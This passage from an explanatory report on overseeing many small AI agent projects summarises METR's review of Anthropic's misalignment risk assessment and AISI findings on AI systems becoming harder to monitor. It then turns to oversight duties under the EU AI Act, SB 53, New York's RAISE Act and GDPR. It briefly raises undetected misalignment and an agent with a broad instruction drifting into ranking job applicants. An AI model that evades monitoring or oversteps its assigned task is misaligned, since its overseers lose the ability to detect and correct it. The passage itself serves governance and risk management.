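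METR reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

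The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their judgment concerns catastrophic harm from one company's models, not everyday errors such as a wrong refund. Still, a firm that rents such models should hesitate to rely on a supplier's public description of its monitoring. It should also expect any safety that comes from the models' limited abilities to shrink as the models improve.

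Monitoring may become less effective. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a firm should remeasure how much its detectors miss whenever it changes models.

### Do current laws cover many small agents?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. These include many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who gets essential public services. The Act requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

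These duties apply to projects of any size. If five of Plan B's thousand projects rank job applicants, each of the five needs proper oversight, even on a budget of $200. A firm that builds its own ranking agent may also count as the system's provider, which brings heavier duties. The other 995 projects may need no human oversight under the Act, whatever harm they could do together, because the Act classifies systems by their use and doesn't add up the risks of a fleet. The firm needs an inventory to find the five, and has to notice if an agent with a general instruction, such as "help us hire faster", starts ranking people.

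Even those five have some time before the high-risk duties apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target the companies that develop the most powerful models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days for such reports. A firm that only rents a model falls outside both laws, no matter how many agents it runs.

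SB 53 also mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A thousand separate harms of $10,000 each would total only $10 million. The two laws could help such a firm indirectly, by making its supplier disclose how it manages the risks of the model that all the firm's projects depend on.

Older laws apply more broadly. Under European data-protection law, a firm that controls personal data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies even to a leak from a $200 project. The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the breach, so if its monitoring is poor, the people affected may not hear about it for months.
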